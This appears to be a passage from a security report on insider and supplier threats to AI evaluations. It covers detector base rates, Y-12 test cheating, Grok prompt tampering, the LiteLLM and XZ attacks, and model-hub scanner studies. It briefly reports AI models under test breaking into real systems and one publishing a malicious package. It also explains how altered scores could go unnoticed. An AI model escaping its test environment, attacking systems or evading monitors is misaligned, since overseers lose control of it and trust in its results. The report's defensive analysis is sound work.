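Suppose that a company has 5,000 staff and five of them are malicious. A monitoring system flags 90% of malicious people and 1% of everyone else. On average it catches 4.5 of the five, but it also flags about 50 of the 4,995 innocent people. The share of alerts that are right is

(5 × 0.90) / (5 × 0.90 + 4,995 × 0.01) = 4.5 / 54.45 ≈ 8%.

About eleven of every twelve people flagged have done nothing wrong, despite the system's low error rates, because innocent people outnumber malicious ones by almost a thousand to one. For half of the alerts to be right, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%. If the system runs every month and makes new mistakes each time, it will produce about 600 false alerts a year, while the number of culprits stays at five.

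Real warning signs do worse than this imaginary detector. In 97% of the 30 CERT cases, the insider's behaviour had worried supervisors or coworkers before the attack. But if one in five ordinary employees also has a feud, a bad review or a run of absences in a given year, a rule that flagged all such behaviour would catch nearly all of the five malicious people and 999 of their colleagues, so only about one alert in 200 would be correct.

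A second check can make alerts much more reliable. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, requiring both to agree leaves an average of about four true alerts and 0.5 false ones, so 89% of alerts are correct. But the errors may not be independent, because both checks may flag an engineer who works at night and moves a lot of data for innocent reasons.

Monitoring fewer people reduces the number of false alerts. If only 200 employees can write to the results store, and malice is no more common among them than elsewhere, the share of correct alerts is still 8%, but the system wrongly flags two people instead of 50. A company can investigate two people fairly. The company can also monitor the files themselves. An unapproved change to a scorer warrants review whoever made it, and detecting it doesn't require judging a colleague's character.

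All of this assumes the company knows its detector's hit rate. It almost certainly doesn't, because it can only test the detector on insiders it has caught.

### Lessons from high-security organisations

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from nuclear sites, intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organisations that take security seriously. Bunn and Sagan chose the cases to illustrate ten mistakes, so the guide is weak evidence of how common each mistake is. It is also not fully independent of the other research, because two of its main statistics on sabotage come from the CERT cases.

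One of their examples shows how frequent false alarms affect the people who must respond to them. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, and reached a building that held enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They set off several alarms, but a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, the cameras guards needed to check them had been broken for months, and the guards had apparently stopped bothering to check.

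An earlier scandal at the same site is more relevant to evaluation because it involved cheating on a test. Wackenhut, the contractor that guarded Y-12, had to defend the site against mock attacks, and its pay could depend on the results. It received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. In January 2004, the Department of Energy's inspector general found that the company had been cheating for many years. Managers had told guards in advance what the attackers would do, and several participants said that defenders had disabled the equipment that recorded hits on them. These insiders had no grudge and wanted to score well, and they included managers, whom a programme aimed at disgruntled junior staff would have missed.

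Bunn and Sagan argue that organisations with carefully selected staff are especially prone to assume that insider problems happen elsewhere. After ordering a military operation against Sikh separatists in 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi refused to move Sikh bodyguards away from her residence, partly because removing them would have hurt her politically. Two of them killed her, including one she had long favoured. AI companies that recruit people for their commitment to a mission could easily make the same mistake, though loyalty is valuable and a company that treated everyone as a suspect would lose it.

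Insiders also act together more often than security planners assume. In a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated an insider conspiracy as a highly credible threat. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland allegedly held the families of two bank managers hostage and stole £26 million from a vault that only two managers together could open. A rule that requires two people to approve a change therefore offers less protection when both face the same threat or stand to earn the same bonus.

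Some of the insiders in the guide meant well, or said that they did. A worker at a Lithuanian nuclear plant allegedly put a virus in its control system to show that security needed improving. A security expert quoted in the guide thinks careless staff may do more damage overall than malicious staff. To reduce disgruntlement, Bunn and Sagan recommend inexpensive measures such as complaint procedures that lead to action, recognition for good work and dealing with bosses who bully. They admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement adds to the risk of the most serious acts.

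### ByteDance and the disrupted training project

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern in August for "maliciously" interfering with the training of AI models. Posts on Chinese social media had already claimed that the incident caused losses in the tens of millions of dollars and affected 8,000 processors. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its online services, commercial projects or large models, according to Rogelberg (2024) in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*. The article's headline still gives the rumoured figure of $10 million in damage.

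ByteDance then sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), another 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode, the company alleges that he tampered with the project's code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. He has repeatedly denied involvement. Lawsuits between Chinese companies and their employees are common, but one this large against an intern is unusual, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). Days later, an image generation paper he co-wrote, which ByteDance published with Peking University, won an award at one of the main AI research conferences, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024). The label "intern" is slightly misleading, since he was doing research near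 the front of the field.

ByteDance dismissed and sued him, but no court ruling appears to be public. The company's claims about tampering and his motive remain allegations.

If the allegation is true, the target was a research training project, at a stage before evaluation. Nobody has accused him of changing a test result. The reported motive fits the CERT pattern of an employee who did not get what he expected, but unlike most of the CERT saboteurs, he would have acted while still employed and with valid access. Press accounts don't explain who noticed the problem or how. They report that ByteDance dismissed him, informed his university and went to court. It is not clear whether the company also changed who could modify a training job, which would be more useful for other developers to know.

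### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has acknowledged two unapproved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. Both affected a deployment control and left the model's weights alone.

The first came to light in February 2025, when users spotted a new instruction in Grok's prompt, which xAI let them read. It told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that the company reversed it as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He also said that Musk was not involved and that the system was "working as it should". This was a generous reading. Users caught the change because they could read the prompt,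 but one employee had still been able to alter what the chatbot told the public without anyone else's approval.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, when Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X who had asked about something else. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification to the prompt that made Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that whoever was responsible had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

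xAI named no one in May and gave no motive. The statement implies that an employee was responsible, since the new checks apply to employees, but it does not say so outright. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" had done it. That is not evidence, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of who edits its instructions.

In both cases, the public noticed before the company announced anything. In February people could read the offending line, and in May the answers were obviously strange. A subtler change might have lasted much longer. If someone had made the chatbot slightly more willing to answer dangerous questions, most users would have noticed nothing odd, and the results of any safety tests xAI had run with the old prompt would no longer have applied to the product. Publishing prompts helps only if the published version is the one in use, which somebody has to check.

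These two incidents fit the CERT profile poorly. The February employee apparently wanted to be helpful, and nothing public suggests that the person behind the May change had lost a job or wanted revenge. Like the CERT cases, though, they involved weak control over who could change a live system. They probably became publicly known because Grok answers in public.

Courts have also examined insider cases at AI companies, but the clearest recent example involves theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026), he had taken hundreds of confidential documents about AI chip technology to build a startup in China. The evidence against Ding was examined in a trial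 lasting two and a half weeks, whereas the public accounts of tampering at ByteDance and xAI rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* broke the news that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Nobody has publicly accused them of altering a model, a test or a safeguard. The case matters here because the people who could report tampering are insiders too, and they may have to share confidential information to do it.

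OpenAI said its investigation found that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a digest of the early coverage. On 9 October the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information they had shared.

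*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reports that the researchers give a different account in statements and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

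These accounts conflict on motive, but less on the facts than they first appear to. A company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator without authorising him to share every document or use every channel, so Korbak could have been doing his job and still have broken a rule. A company can also enforce a real rule selectively, against people whose work has become inconvenient. Deciding between the accounts would require information that is not public: what the three shared, what OpenAI's rules said about it, and how the company had treated other employees who, for commercial reasons, handled similar information in a similar way.

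OpenAI has good reasons for strict rules. Details of an unreleased model or of a security incident could help an attacker, and an outside organisation may store them less safely than the company does. An exemption for anyone who cites safety would also be easy for a thief to abuse, and it would cover sincere employees with bad judgement, like the worker who allegedly infected the control system of the nuclear plant where he worked.

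An insider-threat programme can mistake a whistleblower for a saboteur, because many of the warning signs are the same. Someone who has found a falsified test will probably argue with managers, look at records outside their usual work, become unhappy and talk to people outside the company. Under the critical-path model, these are stressors and concerning behaviours. Shaw and Sellers also count Edward Snowden's disclosures among their examples of hostile insider acts, a label that many of his supporters would reject. The base-rate problem makes this worse, because when most alerts are false, managers have a lot of room to choose which ones to pursue.

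Safety reporting is also one of the few checks on executives. The managers at Y-12 who rigged the security exercises were in charge of the people who knew about it, but some participants eventually talked to the inspector general. An engineer at an AI company who suspected senior staff of hiding bad results would be in a similar position. If company rules required those senior staff to approve any disclosure, the engineer would need their permission to report them.

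Dismissals may also discourage employees from making the reports that security teams rely on. Shaw and Sellers note that coworkers often keep quiet about a colleague's behaviour because they fear retribution or don't want to ruin a career. The three researchers say they fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. There is no public measure of whether it has. If they are right, the company could stop receiving warnings about real saboteurs as well as complaints about its own decisions.

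It would be better for the company to settle the terms before a dispute arises. It could name the outside evaluators whom staff may contact, say what kinds of information they may share, and provide a secure way to share it. For complaints about management, it could give staff a route to someone whom management cannot overrule or dismiss. Employees would then have much less excuse for going around the system, and the company would find it hard to claim a breach of trust if it punished someone for using it. The researchers' letter asks for part of this by urging OpenAI to keep its promise to allow third-party safety monitors inside the company.

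## The record of attacks through software suppliers and vendors

The insiders in the cases above were working for the organisations they harmed, or had recently left them. But most of the people who wrote the code on an evaluation machine have never worked for the AI developer, and the developer may not know who they are. An attacker who tampers with their software or misuses a vendor's access can reach the developer's systems without approaching any of its staff.

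### How an evaluation machine comes to trust strangers

A dependency is outside software that a program needs to run. An evaluation harness might use one package to send questions to a model and another to save the answers, and each of those packages has dependencies of its own. Engineers list the packages they want, and an installer fetches them and all their dependencies from a public index such as the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish.

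The 48 open-source projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured contain 82.6 million lines of code, and their dependencies add another 309 million, nearly four times as much. No company reads all of that. Even very reliable suppliers pose a risk when there are so many of them. Suppose, using an invented rate, that each of the 11,508 packages in the set had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year. A machine that used all of them would have an 11% chance of running at least one malicious package that year, though a real evaluation machine would need only some of these packages.

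A build system turns source code into the program that users install. It usually runs automatically when engineers change the code, and it often holds the passwords for publishing the result. Whoever controls it can ship a program that doesn't match its source. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that in AI, the same build system may also export model checkpoints and deploy the settings for a live model, so an intruder could reach the release process as well as the software.

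Engineers can "pin" a dependency, so that the installer always uses the same version, or they can let the installer take the newest version each time. Taking the newest version brings in security fixes sooner, but it also brings in any new mistakes by the supplier and any malicious release sooner.

A software package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it, so a malicious package in an evaluation harness could typically read the test tasks, use the keys that give access to the model and write to the results store. The sandbox gives little protection because it is meant to contain the model, and the harness's own packages run outside it. Evaluators also keep adding tasks, many of which need extra software. They often install this software as a container image, a prebuilt bundle that may combine several earlier bundles, with no single list of its contents. Model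 files from public hubs can also carry harmful code.

### Four attacks on software suppliers

Four well-known attacks differ in what the victims were wrong to trust:

| Case | Where trust failed | Malicious version available | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion | The supplier's build system | From March 2020, discovered that December | Up to 18,000 customers |
| PyTorch nightly | A package name | 25–30 December 2022 | No count published |
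| XZ Utils | A maintainer | 24 February–29 March 2024 | Test editions of several Linux systems |
| LiteLLM | A security scanner | 24 March 2026, for 40 minutes or 2.5 hours | Over 119,000 downloads |

SolarWinds sold network-monitoring software called Orion to governments and large businesses. Intruders entered its network by September 2019 and later tampered with the system that built Orion, so that finished updates contained a hidden way into customers' networks. The source code that SolarWinds' engineers worked on looked normal, and the company signed and sent out the updates as usual. Customers could not have detected the tampering by checking the signature, because the updates did come from SolarWinds.

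The security company FireEye found the backdoor while investigating a break-in on its own network. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, and the White House later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders had gone on to exploit, or roughly one in 165 customers if all 18,000 installed a compromised update. The intruders were after particular targets. They probably had no interest in most of the exposed customers, but an AI developer about to release a frontier model might well have interested them.

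For years, a single volunteer maintained XZ Utils, a free set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began to do useful work on the project, and over the next two years gained the right to publish new versions. Two versions that Jia Tan published in early 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given the attacker remote control of many servers. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name.

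Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, was testing a database when he noticed remote logins taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned the public 34 days after the first backdoored version came out. Few of the stable systems that companies run had adopted a backdoored version by then, and no break-in through the backdoor is publicly known. Under the definitions used here, Jia Tan, the account behind the attack, was an insider of the XZ project and an outsider to everyone who relied on it. No AI company could have vetted this person or noticed a grievance, and before the attack the account behaved as any project would want a volunteer to behave.

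PyTorch, a framework that many researchers use to train and run neural networks, has an experimental "nightly" version with the latest changes. In 2022 this version needed a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own package index. Someone published another package with the same name on PyPI, the public Python index, and the installer gave PyPI priority. People who installed the nightly version therefore got the stranger's package, although nobody had broken into PyTorch or stolen a password.

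The substitute package collected and sent out files from users' machines, including keys used to log in to other computers. PyTorch (2022) told anyone who had installed the nightly version on Linux through the usual installer during those five days to remove it at once. Files were stolen only if a program loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default, and the stable version was unaffected. PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December but didn't explain how in its statement. It replaced the dependency with one under a new name, registered a placeholder package on PyPI to prevent a repeat, and asked PyPI for ownership of the old name. The package's creator denied malicious intent and said the collected data had since been deleted, according to Wiz's *PyTorch-nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), but the people whose files were taken have no way to check.

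### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program send requests to models from many companies in one format. An evaluation harness that compares models has to do much the same, and the machine running it usually holds an access key for each company's models.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) dates the attack to 24 March 2026, when someone published a malicious version on PyPI at 10:39 UTC and a second one soon afterwards. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and similar secrets and sent them to the attacker. The attacker got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code, according to *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) by Krrish Dholakia and Ishaan Jaff, who run the company behind LiteLLM. They explain that the project had not pinned the scanner, so it took in a compromised version. The scanner ran in the same environment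 as the release tools, where it could read long-lived publishing passwords.

Cesarano and Monperrus treat the LiteLLM case as one of a compromised build pipeline putting malicious code into its own output. LiteLLM's maintainers instead believe that the attacker used stolen credentials to upload the packages directly, bypassing the official release process, and they found no malicious code in the project's public source. The clean source made the attack easier to expose than the one on SolarWinds, because anyone could compare it with the LiteLLM package, which Orion's customers could not do without access to Orion's source.

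InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with discovering the malware in LiteLLM. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* argues that without this bug the theft would still have been going on unnoticed. Trend Micro sells security products and may be overstating the point, since other users or researchers could have found the malware within days. But a version without the bug would almost certainly have gone undetected for longer.

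The sources disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads, while InfoQ reports only that there were over 40,000. PyPI's figures also include a normal rate of about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, which makes it possible to check the two accounts:

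- In 40 minutes, users would normally install about 68,000 copies of all versions together. That leaves room for InfoQ's 40,000 malicious downloads but not for PyPI's 119,000.
- In 2 hours 32 minutes, they would install about 258,000 copies, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest.

PyPI received its first user report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone by LiteLLM's timing. PyPI runs the index and its numbers are consistent, so its longer period is more likely to be right. The number of affected machines is still unknown, because automated systems often download the same package many times. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe because the image pinned its dependencies.

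PyPI now recommends that developers wait a few days before accepting new releases. A three-day wait would have protected everyone from the LiteLLM packages and some people from the PyTorch one, but not from the backdoors in XZ Utils and Orion, which stayed hidden for weeks or months. Waiting also works only if somebody else installs the new version first and notices the problem.

### Claude Mythos Preview

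Vendors can create a similar risk through the access they hold, even if they supply no code. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave 11 named outside organisations and about 40 others access for defensive work, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since.

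Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through one of its third-party vendor environments. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company said it had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. In these statements, Anthropic didn't name the vendor, describe how anyone got in, or confirm that the access took place.

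The rest comes from the press, and most of it goes back to Bloomberg's unnamed source. The evidence was better than hearsay, because the group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) gives these further details of what Bloomberg reported:

- One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials.
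- The group located the model with the help of information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI.
- The source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the story further back, reporting that the intruders at Mercor got in through the LiteLLM compromise. If so, a corrupted security scanner helped unauthorized people use one of the most tightly restricted AI models in the world within about two weeks of the malicious LiteLLM release. Anthropic has not confirmed this chain. The article also blames the LiteLLM breach on fake security credentials from another supplier, which doesn't match LiteLLM's own explanation. Even if every link is correct, the earlier breaches only helped the group that accessed Mythos work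 out where to look. According to press reports, the group still needed a contractor's credentials to get in.

This was a failure of a deployment control, the rule about who could use the model. Nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights or changed anything, though some headlines called the incident a leak. The group reportedly acted out of curiosity and did not use the model for hacking.

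*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought something like this was bound to happen. He told *Fortune* that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. This is a good argument for keeping such lists short, but a shorter list would not have blocked the reported route, because a contractor that evaluates models may need access even if the developer releases the model to nobody.

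The limits on a release therefore depend partly on the contractors' own access rules. The developer can decide which companies get access, but a vendor may decide which of its workers have accounts, how closely they are monitored and how soon their access is removed. Outside testing is one of the main ways to check a developer's claims, but it also gives more people access to unreleased models. Holding evaluators' accounts to the same rules as staff accounts, and having the developer monitor them directly, is a better response than testing less.

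Vendors' mistakes can matter as much as misuse of their accounts. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. A model under test can also become the source of a supply-chain attack. One of these models published a malicious Python package that 15 real systems downloaded, according to Alspach's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (2026).

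### Whether a supplier attack has changed a test result

None of the five cases is publicly known to have altered an AI evaluation result or a release decision, and no well-documented supplier attack elsewhere seems to have done so either. The closest is the Mythos Preview case, in which the group reportedly got around Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, but no one has reported that the group influenced that decision. In the four software cases, the malicious code stole secrets or opened a way into other people's computers.

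This is mildly reassuring about motive. Attackers who get into a popular package seem to want passwords and access, which they can use or sell, and there can't be many buyers for a changed test score. But an empty record says little about whether anyone has tried. Suppose that attackers had altered evaluation results ten times, that the developer noticed one in ten of these attacks, and that it made three in ten of those public. Each attack would then have a 3% chance of reaching the public record, and the chance that none of the ten did would be

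(1 − 0.1 × 0.3)¹⁰ = 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

With these invented numbers, an observer would find no attacks on record about three times out of four, even though all ten had succeeded. An empty record should therefore lower the observer's suspicion only slightly.

The real chance of detection could easily be that low. FireEye found the Orion backdoor only after intruders had used it to get into FireEye's own network. Freund noticed a slow login, and McMahon's machine crashed. The attacks they found had to send data out or accept commands from outside, which defenders can notice, but changing a few stored scores would require neither. Popular packages also have many users who might spot a problem, while a private harness might have a few dozen. Even so, PyPI received only 13 reports about LiteLLM, or about one for every 9,000 downloads.

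Disclosure would also be less likely. PyPI, PyTorch and LiteLLM had to warn the public because other people's machines were at risk. A developer that found a corrupted score in its own results store could correct it and rerun the test, and would be largely free to tell nobody. It would also have a reason to stay quiet, since disclosure would cast doubt on its other results.

A supplier attack may also take a long time to affect a test. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. Someone who stole an evaluation team's keys in March could use them months later, and investigators might never connect the two events. A developer that had run the malicious version of LiteLLM could check for altered scores by rescoring its saved transcripts and comparing the scores with those in the results store. Publishing the findings would give outsiders far better evidence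 than they have if the developer says nothing.

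## Measurements of model registries and evaluation software

The public record of supplier attacks includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. Researchers can partly make up for this by examining the files and software that people download, whether or not anyone has attacked them. Public model registries, usually called hubs, make this easy because anyone can browse them. The largest, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026.

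### Vulnerable files, malicious files and attacks

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger by accident, and an attack as an adversary's intentional act. The distinction matters for model files because many come in a format that can run code while the model loads. Scanners may flag such a file as vulnerable even if it contains no harmful code. The file is malicious if somebody has planted harmful code in it, but an attack succeeds only if a victim loads the file on a machine where that code works.

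*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Protect AI, a security company that scans Hugging Face, had found 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. That is equivalent to 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories it had scanned. The paper also cites a three-month study of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a disclosure of roughly a hundred more in February 2024. None of these figures measures the number of victims. The share of flagged models that are malicious is probably small, but it can't be calculated from these counts because they cover different periods.

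### Flaws in the software that loads models

Digregorio and colleagues reviewed how five popular machine-learning frameworks and five hubs handle shared models. They then searched by hand for flaws in two tools presented as secure ways to share complete models: the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework for building neural networks, and Skops, a library for saving models made with the scikit-learn framework.

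Researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in Skops and three in Keras. Each could let a malicious model file run the attacker's code on the user's machine. Their severity scores ranged from 7.3 to 8.7 out of 10, all in the "high" band. The developers fixed all six, in Skops 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 and in a series of Keras releases up to 3.11.3. Google's security team at first declined to act on one of the Keras flaws, saying safe mode wasn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary, but the Keras team fixed it anyway.

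A published fix protects only the people who install it, and Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras versions from 2023 still had many more downloads than most newer releases.

Before this study, the public catalogue of software flaws had no entry for Keras's safe mode and only one for Skops. The lack of entries evidently reflected how little anyone had looked more than how secure the tools were. A short list of known flaws would likewise be weak evidence of security for evaluation harnesses, registry software and experiment trackers, which log the settings and results of training and test runs.

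The nearest broad count comes from *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), which examined 295 GitHub security advisories for packages related to large language models (LLMs). The advisories named 99 types of weakness. The most common were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, all familiar from conventional software. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that High and Medium severity ratings dominate in both LLM-related and ordinary software. These figures cover LLM software in general, so they don't give a number, a severity or a repair rate for harnesses, trackers or registries. Developers can look up the advisories for each tool they use, but a harness that a company wrote for itself will usually have no public record of its flaws.

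### Why scanners disagree

Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven malicious and four harmless test models to Hugging Face, with the company's permission, to see how its scanners would label them. They ran the tests several weeks after the flaws became public.

| Test models | Labelled "Unsafe" | Labelled "Safe" | No final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 malicious | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 harmless | 2 | 2 | 0 |

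Eleven hand-picked files can't give an error rate for the whole hub, but they show that its scanners can miss malicious files and flag harmless ones. Hugging Face combines several scanners and displays the most severe verdict. This catches malicious files that only one scanner recognises, but it also passes on every scanner's false alarms. The two malicious files marked "Safe" were of a kind the scanners could not assess, so "not assessed" would have been a more accurate label. In a survey by the same researchers, 39 of 53 practitioners said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners. The researchers recruited them through social media and direct contact, so they may not be typical.

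Scanners also differ in what they count as a problem. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, examined models that come with their own code, which can run when a user loads the model. They checked the code that loading could reach, using several tools including Bandit and Semgrep, which search source code for risky patterns. The table gives the share of repositories that each tool flagged on the three largest hubs in the study.

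| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.73% | 15.94% |

OpenCSG looks by far the worst in Bandit's results and marginally the best in Semgrep's. More than three-quarters of Bandit's findings on these hubs concerned error handling, and most of those came from one low-severity coding habit. Semgrep mainly found unsafe loading of stored data, which is much closer to what an attacker would need. Neither tool's percentage estimates how many models are malicious.

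The choice of denominator can change the measured rate just as much. Bandit flagged 2,824 Hugging Face repositories, which is 7.70% of those with custom code but 0.13% of all repositories, because only 1.74% contain custom code.

### Flagged models in other people's software

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) looked for signs that flagged models were being used, since a dangerous file does little harm if nobody uses it. They started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026, and searched GitHub for code containing the models' exact names.

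They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project. There were 21,313 references altogether, spread over 5,040 repositories. The models also turned up elsewhere:

- 136 had served as the starting point for 419 further models, of which 43 were flagged as well.
- 68 appeared in repositories that produced 185 software packages, mostly container images.
- 657 appeared in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face.

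These are counts of references in source files, and a reference doesn't prove that anyone ran the file, loaded the model or suffered an attack. The most frequently referenced model was a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated software testing. A better example of real use is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which appeared in 449 repositories. The search would also have missed private code, so the counts could understate or overstate use.

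Nguyen and colleagues describe flagged models as vulnerable in some places and as confirmed malicious in others. A flag alone doesn't confirm that a model is malicious. In the upload test, Protect AI's scanner marked two harmless models as suspicious.

They also analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the repositories to see how developers used the models. None of the recurring patterns they extracted included a step that checked a model's provenance or cleaned the file before use. Their method picks out the most common patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects. Still, checking is clearly not normal practice in this sample, and some developers had explicitly enabled the option that lets a model run its own code.

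### Broken files with no attacker

Faulty models can spread without anyone tampering with them. Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it can run on an ordinary computer. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested quantized models from the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, to see whether they worked.

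The study covered all 305 eligible files from 15 families of models that can write code, including 14 uncompressed ones for comparison. Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short programming tasks, then ran the suspiciously weak ones on a full benchmark of 164 tasks. Seven files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six of them solved nothing, and the seventh solved six tasks. All seven were heavily compressed versions of small models, with at most four billion parameters. They produced text at normal speed without crashing or displaying an error.

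Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights using the same compression recipe, and the results matched the published weights exactly, so nobody had corrupted or altered those files. The fault lay in applying that recipe to those models. The recipe left out calibration, a step that uses sample text to decide which weights to preserve most accurately. Adding calibration to one model raised its scores at three compression levels from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks out of 164. A smaller model from the same family worked without calibration, so the recipe alone does not predict failure.

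An evaluator who tested one of these files for dangerous programming skills would conclude that the model had none. That would be accurate for the file but badly wrong for the original model or a better compressed version of it. The file's hash would still match the registry's, and an investigation would find no intruder.

An earlier version of the study had blamed defective conversions, and only the rebuilds showed that this was wrong. A fault in the scorer also marked one of the 15 tasks as failed for every file, because the task's slow tests could exceed the time limit when many tests ran at once. After a correction, 275 of the 305 files passed that task and the number that failed the first screening stage fell from 50 to 39, but the seven failures did not change.

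Patodiya also ran 49 other tasks on 66 files that had passed the screen, and none was non-functional. If those 66 were a random sample, the failure rate among files that pass could still be as high as about 4.5%, by the same 3/*n* rule. Screening takes about 30 seconds of generation per file, so publishing without it is hard to justify. When Patodiya downloaded the five rebuilt failures again in October 2026, two months after the original tests, the library was still distributing identical copies.

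### Signatures and records

A digital signature lets a user check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) has the best available count of signatures on models, with data up to the end of 2023. The researchers compared Hugging Face with registries for other kinds of software, including only packages with at least five versions or recorded changes.

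| Registry | Contents | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | AI models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

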